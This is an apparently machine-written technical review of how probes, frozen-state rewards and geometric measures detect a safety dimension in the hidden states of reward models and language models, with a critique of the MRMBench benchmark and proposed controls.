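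Later work disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is unlike natural language because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the hidden states and the probe's capacity, and selectivity does not cleanly separate their effects. Researchers still use control tasks in 2026, usually as one check among several.

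When applied to harm, this control can reveal a shortcut only if the random labels belong to something that recurs across answers. If every answer gets its own random label, a probe can't memorise anything that helps on new answers, so the control only confirms that the test set is clean. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences in this way, and its control accuracy on a two-way task stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a probe could score well by detecting a hidden state's position in a text. One of its controls gives each position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position.

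For harm, the prompt's topic could replace position. A researcher could give each topic, such as weapons or tax, one random label and test how well the probe predicts these labels. A second control could shuffle the real labels among answers on the same topic, which would keep each topic's rate of harm but break the link between each label and its answer. The probe's margin over this second control would measure what it detects about the answer beyond the topic.

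### MRMBench and its harmlessness scores

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MRMBench in full, and Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) present a shorter AAAI conference version. The benchmark has six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels for the last five come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has a rating from 0 to 4 for each quality.

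The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 12,215 answers for training and 1,000 for testing. The easy version of the task has two labels, harmful and harmless. The hard version adds a third for minor harm. In both, the probe is a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the end token. Huo and colleagues trained it for one pass over the data in batches of 128, tried three learning rates, and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set.

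The table shows the harmlessness accuracy, in per cent, of selected reward models, each next to the baseline that Huo and colleagues list in the same size group.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Baseline | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 87.3 | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4 | 75.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.0 | 85.6 | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4 | 75.6 |
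| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1 | 83.2 | 81.4 | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 72.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 79.3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 48.0 | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 78.1 | 73.1 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 45.5 | Gemma-2-2B | 68.7 | 68.4 |

With 1,000 test items, sampling error on a score near 85% is about 2 points either way, so the 10.5-point gap in the first row is not noise. But GPM ("general preference model") is meant to go beyond the Bradley-Terry formula, so that row is probably not evidence about the Bradley-Terry loss. Skywork-Reward is a better example because it has an ordinary scalar head, and it leads the same baseline by 8.6 points.

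By contrast, in the last two rows, UltraRM-13B scores 23.6 points below its baseline and RM-Gemma-2B 14.2 points below its own. Taken at face value, this would mean that preference training made information about harm harder to read in these models, or erased it.

### Probes that always give the same answer

UltraRM-13B, RM-Gemma-2B and hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b all score exactly 54.5 on the easy version, though they have 13 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion parameters respectively. On the other five tasks, RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7, 74.5, 72.5, 90.9 and 82.2, and the 3-billion-parameter model never differs from it by more than 0.2 points. UltraRM-13B has nearly the same five scores in the wrong columns, as if the helpfulness score had been moved to the end of the row.

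A probe that gives every test item the same label would produce this pattern, because its accuracy depends only on how common that label is. Huo and colleagues give label counts only for the training data, but the harmlessness counts can still be used to check this explanation. In the easy version, 5,727 training answers have one label and 6,488 have the other. The hard version keeps the group of 5,727 whole and splits the other into groups of 5,583 and about 900. (The printed figure is 950, but the totals add up only with 905.) A probe that always gives the most common training label would therefore choose the label of the 6,488 group in the easy version and that of the 5,727 group in the hard version. Its two accuracies would add up to 100%, as RM-Gemma-2B's do (54.5% and 45.5%).

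The 54.5 is thus almost certainly the score from giving the same answer every time. The table compares RM-Gemma-2B's scores on the easy version with the share of the most common training label and with two other scores, all in per cent. It omits UltraRM-13B's misplaced numbers.

| Task | Most common training label | RM-Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Highest of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
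| Harmlessness | 53.1 | 54.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 58.2 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 75.3 |
| Correctness | 60.4 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 77.2 |
| Coherence | 68.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| Complexity | 86.6 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Verbosity | 75.2 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 |

On coherence, complexity and verbosity, no model beats the score apparently achievable by always giving the same answer by more than 0.3 points. The averages across tasks are therefore a poor measure of what the probes learned. RM-Gemma-2B averages 74.4, higher than four of the five baselines in the main comparison, even though its probes seem to have learned nothing. Huo and colleagues use the averages to argue that preference training makes reward models capture human preferences, but the easy tasks other than harmlessness give that claim little support.

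Harmlessness is the exception. On the easy version, three models score 54.5 and all the others score at least 62.8. The best models score more than 30 points above what a constant answer would get. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's harmlessness score of 90.9 matches the recurring complexity score only by coincidence.

FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM and another reward model, ArmoRM, have identical results on all six hard tasks, probably for the harmless reason that ArmoRM reuses FsfairX's hidden layers.

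### Why a probe can miss what is there

A probe that gives the same output for every input has failed, but the hidden states may still contain the information. The name of hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b suggests that its developers trained it on HH-RLHF, yet its probes seem to give constant outputs for both harmlessness and helpfulness. It would be strange if the model's last layer contained no information about either.

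Short training is a more likely cause. A single pass through 12,215 answers in batches of 128 gives 96 updates, and the highest learning rate Huo and colleagues tried was 0.00005. If they used Adam, the usual optimiser, each weight would move by roughly the learning rate per update, or about 0.005 in total. If all hidden states share a large common component and harm changes them only slightly, the fastest way to reduce the loss is to use the common component to predict the more frequent label. Ninety-six small updates may achieve little else.

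The benchmark's results show that its probes miss information they could have extracted. Merging a three-label probe's answers in the same way as the labels produces a two-label probe, and every correct answer stays correct. The best possible score on the easy, two-label version therefore cannot be lower than the score on the hard, three-label version. RM-Mistral-7B scores 79.3 on the hard version and 67.3 on the easy one, so its easy probe fell at least 12 points short of the best possible score. On the hard coherence task, ten models score between 17.0 and 21.5%, although always answering "coherent" would score about 72.6%.

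The probes' brief training also complicates the favourable comparisons. If every number in the hidden states doubled, the same small change in a probe's weights would have twice the effect on its output. Reward training could therefore raise a probe's accuracy by enlarging a separation that already existed in the hidden states. Skywork-Reward's lead over LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct might shrink if both probes trained until their losses stopped falling, but MRMBench does not test this.

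Huo and colleagues repeated the probing of eight leading models with three random seeds. The models' rankings correlated at 0.895 on the easy version and 0.885 on the hard one, so the results are fairly repeatable, though they would also be repeatable if the probe consistently stopped too early.

MRMBench has no control task and does not match harmful and harmless items by topic. In its training data, a reply about tracking a person's location with GPS or phone apps is labelled harmful, and a reply agreeing that brownies would suit a school cake drive is labelled harmless. A probe could separate these by topic without detecting whether the reply itself is harmful. Contamination is a smaller worry, because Huo and colleagues took test items from the original validation split and left out reward models known to have been trained on similar data.

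### What the baselines are

The comparison with baselines bears on whether preference training induced the separation, but Huo and colleagues contradict themselves about how the baselines were trained. They write in the main text that the five baselines "have been trained as reward models using preference data", but in the captions of the full result tables they write that the baselines had no training on preference data.

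The captions are more likely to be right than the main text. The tables list the baselines under the public names of ordinary language models, and the discussion treats LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model that others used as a starting point for training their reward models. The training appendix also doesn't describe any reward training for the baselines. However, the conference version repeats the sentence from the main text and adds that the preference data were open-source, so a writing error doesn't fully explain the discrepancy.

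If the main text is right, the 10.5-point gap is between two kinds of preference training and may understate the full effect of such training. If the captions are right, the baselines had still gone through preference training. Meta used RLHF to turn LLaMA 2 into a chat model and also trained its Llama 3 instruct models on preferences. Any gain over these baselines would therefore be on top of earlier safety training.

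The reward models in each group were also not necessarily trained from that group's baseline. Huo and colleagues probe several layers of GPM-Gemma-2B, the highest of which is layer 18. That fits Google's original Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. The baseline, Gemma-2-2B, belongs to the next generation and has 26. The Gemma comparison therefore mixes the effect of preference training with differences between two language models.

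Even a perfectly matched baseline might be at a disadvantage here. A language model uses its last hidden state to predict the next token, and little is left to predict after an end token. A reward model uses the same state to summarize the whole answer. Harm might be just as readable in the language model at another layer or an earlier token. If so, preference training would have only moved existing information to the last position.

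### Distance to cluster centres

Huo and colleagues also propose *inference-time probing*, a method meant to show which qualities a reward model relies on when it scores an answer. For each task they sort the validation items by label, take the last-layer hidden states, and compute the centre of each group. For a new answer they measure the straight-line distance from its hidden state h to each centre c:

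distance = ‖h − c‖

They interpret a small distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the reward relies more on whether the answer is harmful.

The formula does not support that interpretation, because it leaves out the reward head. Suppose w = (0, 1), so that the reward is the second number in the hidden state, and suppose the harmless centre is at (1, 0). A hidden state at (1, 0) lies on the centre and one at (5, 0) lies 4 units away, but both get a reward of zero. Moving between them changes the distance without affecting the score, so the distance is evidence about whether harmlessness can be read from the hidden state, but not about whether the reward depends on it.

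One published example pairs a question about making a pipe bomb with a refusal. The pair's hidden state lies fairly close to the harmlessness centres, and Huo and colleagues observe that items near those centres typically contain more harmful language. Since the response is a refusal, the closeness may reflect the topic of the question.

These distances can be used to filter training samples. Huo and colleagues used a reward model trained on 400,000 preference pairs to train an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and skipped any sample whose hidden state lay more than 140 units from every centre. The assistant won 62.5% of comparisons against the model it started from, compared with about 57% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when the same number of samples were skipped at random.

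A further test suggests that the harmful and harmless labels add little. The win rate in the appendix was 63.5% with two centres per task and 63.0% with one, which merges harmful and harmless items into a single group. Separating the two groups therefore adds half a point at most. Most of the benefit comes from discarding answers that resemble none of the labelled data, for which the reward is presumably less reliable.

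### Correlation with the behaviour of trained assistants

If a reward model's hidden states capture a quality well, an assistant trained with it might improve on that quality. To test this, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using five amounts of preference data (50,000 to 400,000 pairs) and two starting models (3 and 8 billion parameters). They used each one to train the same assistant with PPO, then compared the result with the original assistant. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy on the hard version and the assistant's win rate was above 0.8. On overall performance, MRMBench's correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, both of which test accuracy on pairs of answers.

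The correlation rests on only ten points, which differ only in the amount of data and the size of the starting model. Increasing either would plausibly improve both the probe scores and the assistant, so the correlation could arise even if the reward did not depend on the direction that the probe found. The correlation does support using the benchmark to choose between reward models from the same series.

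The harmlessness measure takes its prompts from XSTest, a test suite that checks whether assistants refuse too readily. But the judge only decides which response is less harmful, so an assistant that refused everything would do well.

The series would also be a good starting point for testing whether preference training causes the separation, because the starting models and the amounts of data are known. The test would still need controls, such as reward models trained on shuffled labels.

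### Below the last layer

Nobody appears to have published trained safety probes for every layer of a Bradley-Terry reward model. The nearest result from MRMBench is a small check in which Huo and colleagues probed layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and four layers of GPM-Gemma-2B. The top layer did best. But both are GPM models, so they were probably not trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. Hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude with depth, which would favour later layers when probes are trained briefly.

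*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, tracks the score difference between two answers through the layers and records where it first reaches half its final size. On 200 safety pairs from RewardBench, this happened on average 90% of the way through Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, or around layer 29 of 32. In ArmoRM, the average was 78%, with more variation between pairs.

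At these depths, the preference becomes a reward. Safety could be readable in much earlier layers, along a direction that later layers convert into reward, and measuring the score difference would miss it. Other methods, including the sparse autoencoders of *SAFER* (2025), have examined the middle layers of reward models, but they measure different things from a probe.

Results from ordinary language models cannot replace probes of a reward model's intermediate layers. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found that safety probes did better in later layers of an instruction-tuned model but showed no such trend in a base model. The best layer to probe thus seems to depend on how a model was trained, and reward training differs from both pretraining and instruction tuning. Last-layer evidence cannot show whether a reward model's intermediate layers contain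 a safety dimension, or whether preference training changed one that was already there. Answering these questions would require training probes to convergence on the same items, at every layer of both the reward model and the exact model it was trained from.

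## Separation in models that had no preference training

A researcher can credit preference training with a safety dimension only by showing that the starting model lacked it or had it more weakly. If the test is so easy that a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on both models, the comparison is uninformative because the score has almost no room to improve, whatever training did to the hidden states.

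The starting model's earlier training also matters. Pretraining trains a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, which may include refusals, and many developers add preference training before release. Testing what a network separates without any alignment therefore requires a model that has only been pretrained. Comparison with an aligned baseline, such as the Llama models in MRMBench, can reveal at most what reward training added to earlier alignment.

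Even a model that has only been pretrained may have learned from text about alignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Alibaba's pretrained Qwen models refuse a substantial share of requests before any instruction tuning, and infers that their pretraining data contain examples relevant to alignment. Web text now includes many chatbot conversations, some with refusals, so a recent base model is probably a worse baseline than an old one for what models learn without such examples.

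### What probes find in ordinary language models

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* that safe and unsafe texts separate along a single direction in one layer of a model. They searched for the layer where the two kinds of text were easiest to separate and fitted a linear classifier there, without changing the model's weights. They tested the method on safety classification, toxicity detection and prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to hijack a model), and in 16 languages besides English. They used both encoders, which read a whole text at once, and decoders, which read left to right and are the usual basis for reward models. They call the representations pretrained, but researchers often use that word for any model they did not train themselves, including aligned ones. The result is therefore good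 evidence that a safety direction can exist without reward training, but weaker evidence that it can exist without any alignment.

The same doubt applies to *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses linear probes to find safety-related neurons in many layers of a language model and combines them into a detector of harmful content. The method does not change the model's weights, but the model's developers may have aligned it beforehand.

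Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, probed the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B at the last token of each prompt. They report F1 scores of 99.1% on plain prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. Meta released this model in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and Khatri and colleagues do not specify which one they used. The name without a suffix usually refers to the pretrained version, but they describe attackers as trying to bypass the model's alignment training, so it would be unsafe to treat their result as a pretrained baseline.

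They also conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the hidden states, but their experiment did not test this. Their probe is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, which can succeed even when no single direction separates the classes. They did not run it on a random network either, which would have shown how much of the score the probe could get from the wording alone.

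*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* comes closer to the comparison needed here, because it applies one method to both the base and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B. The data are question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, labelled by type of harm. The method passes each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It then fits a small number of flat boundaries, usually two, and classifies an item as unsafe if it lies beyond any of them. The table shows percentage accuracy at layer 32, the last layer, for the twelve categories with a result for both versions, in the paper's order.

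| Type of harm | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Discrimination | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Drugs | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Financial crime | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Hate speech | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Unethical behaviour | 96.3 | 80.6 |
| Privacy violation | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm | 97.5 | 89.4 |
| Terrorism | 96.4 | 90.0 |
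| Violence | 97.2 | 84.5 |

The base and aligned models differ by less than a point in the first seven categories, which include child abuse and hate speech. In the last five, which include violence and self-harm, the base model trails by 5 to 16 points. The position of these gaps is suspicious, because five gaps placed at random among twelve categories would be the last five only about once in 800 times. A change in the experimental set-up partway through the list would explain the pattern at least as well as an effect of alignment that differs between kinds of harm. A second way of choosing the initial boundaries produced the same split, so the pattern does not depend on one method of initialisation.

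The two versions may also differ in which layers hold the safety information. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its accuracy was 0.929 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 0.661 in Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, but −0.210 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* suggests that instruction tuning concentrates safety information in later layers. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two 9B models overlap widely, from −0.05 to 0.93 for the instruction-tuned model and from −0.79 to 0.56 for the base model. Accuracy also varied by only about 3 points between the layers of any one model. The base model still separated safe from unsafe content without a depth trend.

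Alignment may reorganise structure that pretraining created. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compares pretrained and aligned models and reports that harmful output can drop sharply in aligned models with little loss of usefulness, while the trade-off is much worse in pretrained ones. It also follows OLMo-3-7B, which has published checkpoints from every stage of training, and concludes that alignment changes both how the model encodes harmfulness and when it refuses. These findings concern the weights a model uses to write harmful text. A reward model only has to recognise such text, so the same reorganisation may not occur in it.

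### Rewards computed from frozen states

Another way to measure inheritance is to freeze the language model and use preference labels to train only a small scoring function that computes a reward from the model's hidden states. If that function ranks answers as well as a fully trained reward model, the information it needs was already in the hidden states.

In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) scored answers using the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, a base model which they say had not undergone safety alignment such as RLHF. They ran each prompt and answer from PKU-SafeRLHF through the model and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They used a separate linear support vector machine for each layer, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, and combined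 the outputs into one score using learned weights. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, so the chosen answer must outscore the rejected one by a set amount.

They then had the language model write eight answers to each prompt and used either the frozen-state score or a trained 7-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best one. Of all the answers, 33.4% were toxic, compared with 20.8% of those the frozen-state score ranked first and 16.2% of those the reward model ranked first. The frozen-state score achieved about 73% of the trained model's reduction in toxicity. On this measure, a network with no preference training already had most of what a reward model needs to rank answers by safety, though reward training reduced toxicity further.

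One worry about MRMBench is that the last token's hidden state in a language model may hold little information about the answer as a whole. When Deng and colleagues replaced that state with the average over all tokens, the selected answers were more toxic in seven of eight tests. This suggests that the last token's state is a good place to read safety, even in the base model.

Two further results weaken the case for inheritance. Across three safety benchmarks, picking answers by the frozen-state score lowered the average toxic rate from 41.1% to 25.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% in Llama-2-13B. Yet when Deng and colleagues plotted the hidden states, safe and unsafe answers differed more clearly in the 13B model than in the 7B one, so a visible separation evidently does not guarantee a useful reward.

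They also noticed, in a handful of examples from the unaligned models, that unsafe answers tended to be longer and more complex, while safe ones tended to be concise. If this holds generally, some of the score's success may come from length. The trained reward model could have used length too, so we cannot tell from the 73% how much of the inherited structure concerns harm.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used much less data and a different kind of starting model, Gemma-2-9B-it, which Google had already instruction-tuned. They froze the model and trained a small network on top of layer 31 with 1,000 labelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. This network picked the preferred answer in 94.7% of held-out pairs. Their main method, SparseRM, reduces the hidden state to its positions along 256 directions selected from a sparse autoencoder, and scored 94.4%. It still scored 93.0% when random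 directions replaced the selected ones.

The test set had 1,000 items, so sampling error is about 1.5 points either way, and the three scores are hard to tell apart. The strong result for random directions suggests that the information is spread widely through the hidden state and that a small network can recover it from many arbitrary projections. This fits poorly with a single privileged safety direction but does not rule one out, since a strong direction would also affect every projection not orthogonal to it.

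In Liu and colleagues' tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, SparseRM beat most of the fine-tuned reward models. But those models, like SparseRM, had only 1,000 labelled examples, while public reward models often train on tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Scarce data favour a small head trained on frozen hidden states, because a large network has more ways to overfit. The result shows that an aligned model's hidden states are enough for good safety rankings. It does not show what full-scale reward training would add, and because the model was already aligned, it cannot show what came from pretraining.

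The choice of loss affected accuracy more than the choice of directions did. SparseRM reached 94.0% with the Bradley-Terry loss and 94.4% with its default loss, which also compares pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained it on single answers, each labelled as chosen or rejected, accuracy fell to 85.7%. The frozen states therefore supported comparisons within a prompt better than a single dividing line for all prompts. This would be expected, because pairwise data do not set a common zero across prompts.

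### Value biases that survive reward training

Frozen-state rewards show that a starting model contains usable information, but not that an ordinary reward model keeps it after all its weights have changed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information persists, using values other than safety. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher and words about communion, such as "love", lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing ever.

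The same difference appears in the language models' own word probabilities, including those of the pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma and Llama across their shared vocabulary by treating Llama as if it were the result of training Gemma on a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the implied reward is log q − log p, up to scaling and a constant. They multiplied this by the average of p and q so that words neither model is likely to say would not dominate the ranking. A word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 gets 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

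They also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the Bradley-Terry loss and the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. When they varied the amount of data, it appeared to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs.

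Preference training therefore changed what the models rewarded, but the starting model still influenced those rewards. Christian and colleagues trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. This probably preserved more of the starting model's influence than training every weight would have.

These results don't measure safety or hidden layers directly. The nearest category is moral vocabulary about care, which Gemma-based reward models ranked higher than Llama-based ones when asked for the best thing and lower when asked for the worst. If the treatment of harm also varies by model family, two reward models trained on identical safety comparisons could end up with different safety structure. A researcher who compared a Llama reward model with a Gemma language model would then mistake a difference between families for an effect of preference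 training. The findings of Christian and colleagues are therefore a good reason to compare a reward model with the exact checkpoint from which it started.

### Words and formats as shortcuts

A probe can score highly on a starting model for reasons unrelated to harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear support vector machines to separate malicious from harmless prompts using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

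The probes did far worse on new datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and malicious ones from BeaverTails flagged only 41.7% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 14.0% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, neither of which it had seen. Part of such a failure could come from the threshold, since a probe might rank malicious prompts above harmless ones in the new data but still score most of the malicious ones below the cut-off it learned in training. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not AUROC, so their figures exaggerate the failure if this happened.

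The threshold cannot be the whole explanation. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained on malicious prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless prompts from Alpaca, flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and only 0.4% of the malicious AdvBench prompts. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would mistake AdvBench prompts for harmless ones.

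To test the influence of phrasing directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose malicious training examples came from AdvBench, correctly labelled only 20.6% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe thus relied mostly on phrasing. Individual words also mattered, since harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process triggered false alarms 40 to 80% of the time.

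The hidden states may still contain information about harm despite these results. Form and harm went together in the training data, so a probe could fit the data using either one. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, each model classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly on every dataset. Better training data or a better choice of layers may help probes recover some of this information. Jiao and colleagues report that their detector, which combines probes from many layers, generalises better to unseen benchmarks than existing guard models do, but they make that comparison with guard models rather than with single-layer probes like Wang and colleagues'.

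Wang and colleagues ran the same probe on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, training it on BeaverTails and Alpaca. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent on held-out prompts from those datasets and on AdvBench.

| Model | Version | Training datasets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Base | 99.2 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Instruction-tuned | 99.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 99.6 | 46.7 |
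| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 99.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 99.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 99.6 | 43.4 |

The paper states that the instruction-tuned models do slightly better on new data, but its figures show this only for Gemma. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the sampling error on each score is about 4 points either way, and none of the differences is clear. Since the probe seems to have relied mainly on form, it is safer to conclude that alignment did not change how readable the form was than that it adds nothing to the readability of harm.

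Such cues are available even in an untrained network, which gives each word its own random vector. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a linear probe can pick out particular words. Maruyama and Pace report a similar result from early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, in an unreviewed LessWrong post that the forum's filter automatically rejected. The directions they fitted reached an AUROC of about 0.9, which fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 when Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts. The figures need independent confirmation, but they agree with the high probe accuracy that Hewitt and Liang found on an untrained network.

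The problem is milder for the frozen-state rewards. Both answers in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can't use the prompt's topic to identify the preferred one, though it could still use length, stock phrases and tone. SparseRM reports 94% accuracy on that dataset but gives no random-network result for comparison, so it is unclear how close an untrained network would come.

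### Controls for a claim of inducement

A sound claim that preference training induced a safety dimension needs at least these controls:

- The exact starting checkpoint, at every layer, because training may move information from one layer to another. If that checkpoint was already aligned, its pretrained ancestor belongs in the comparison as well.
- A random network with the same architecture and the same division of text into tokens. Its score estimates how much a probe can get from the words alone.
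- Reworded tests in which safe and unsafe items share the same range of lengths and phrasings. Both sides need rewording. If a researcher rephrases only the harmless items, the rephrasing can become a new cue.
- Unseen datasets that each contain safe and unsafe items, with AUROC reported next to accuracy, so that a shifted threshold does not look like lost information.
- The same probe on every network, with the same training items, hidden states rescaled to a common size, and training that continues until the loss stops falling.

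Fitting a new probe to each network tests whether safety can be read from its hidden states, while applying the starting model's probe to the reward model tests whether the original direction still tracks safety after training. If the new probe does well and the old one fails, training may have only rotated the hidden states, so a new direction would not by itself mean that the reward model contains new information.

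The table shows what three invented sets of results would imply about the claim. The numbers are AUROCs on reworded items from an unseen dataset, with a new probe trained for each network.

| Random network | Starting model | Reward model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | The test still contains surface cues |
| 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.94 | The reward model inherited the separation |
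| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Reward training strengthened the separation |

Even the third set of results would not show that the annotators' preferences caused the gain. Reward training also exposes the network to thousands of additional texts, many of them about harmful requests, and uses the last hidden state to score an answer instead of predicting a token. A second reward model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same texts but with the preference labels shuffled, would separate the effect of the labels from these other changes. The labels would account for the gain if this model stayed near 0.75, but not if it also rose to 0.92.

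## Geometric measurements of safety in hidden states

A probe's AUROC measures how well a trained classifier separates safe from unsafe items. Geometric measures describe how far apart the hidden states of the two groups lie, how widely each group spreads, and how the direction between the groups relates to the reward head. Most need no training, so they avoid MRMBench's problem of probes whose training stopped too early. But it is easy to mistake a large distance for good separation, especially when comparing a network before and after preference training.

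### Distance and spread

The simplest measure is a difference of averages. A researcher averages the hidden states of many safe texts at one layer, does the same for unsafe texts, and subtracts:

δ = μ_safe − μ_unsafe

The length ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two centres. Dividing δ by its length gives the unit vector v, which points from the unsafe centre to the safe one, and v · h is each text's projection onto v.

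Suppose the projections of safe texts follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsafe texts follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we draw one text of each kind, the difference between their projections has mean 2 and standard deviation √(1 + 1) = 1.414. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2 / 1.414) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921

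where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If every number in every hidden state doubles, the means become 4 and 0 and the standard deviations become 2. The distance has doubled, but the AUROC is Φ(4 / 2.828), which is still 0.921.

| Change to the hidden states | Means | Standard deviation | Distance | Fisher ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.921 |
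| Every number doubles | 4 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.921 |
| The gap doubles, the spread stays the same | 4 and 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.998 |
| The gap doubles, the spread triples | 4 and 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.827 |

The distance is 4 in each of the last three rows, but the separation is unchanged in one, better in another and worse in the third. A larger distance after training therefore does not necessarily mean better separation. Reward training could easily increase the distance without improving separation, because lengthening all the hidden states increases both the distance and the score differences, and larger score differences lower the loss on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

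The Fisher ratio in the table corrects for this by comparing the spread between the groups with the spread within them:

F = (m_safe − m_unsafe)² / (s_safe² + s_unsafe²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. If the projections are normally distributed, the AUROC equals Φ(√F). A version for whole hidden states divides ‖δ‖² by the sum of the two groups' average squared distances from their own centres. This ratio can be tiny even when one dimension separates the groups well. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group means differ by 2 on only one dimension, the ratio is 4 / 8,192, or about 0.0005, but the AUROC along that dimension is 0.921.

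Another weakness of the mean difference is sampling noise. Suppose each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If someone splits 200 texts at random into two groups of 100, the centres of the groups will lie about 9 apart by chance alone. Real hidden states usually vary mainly along far fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller, but researchers should still compute v on one set of texts and measure separation on another.

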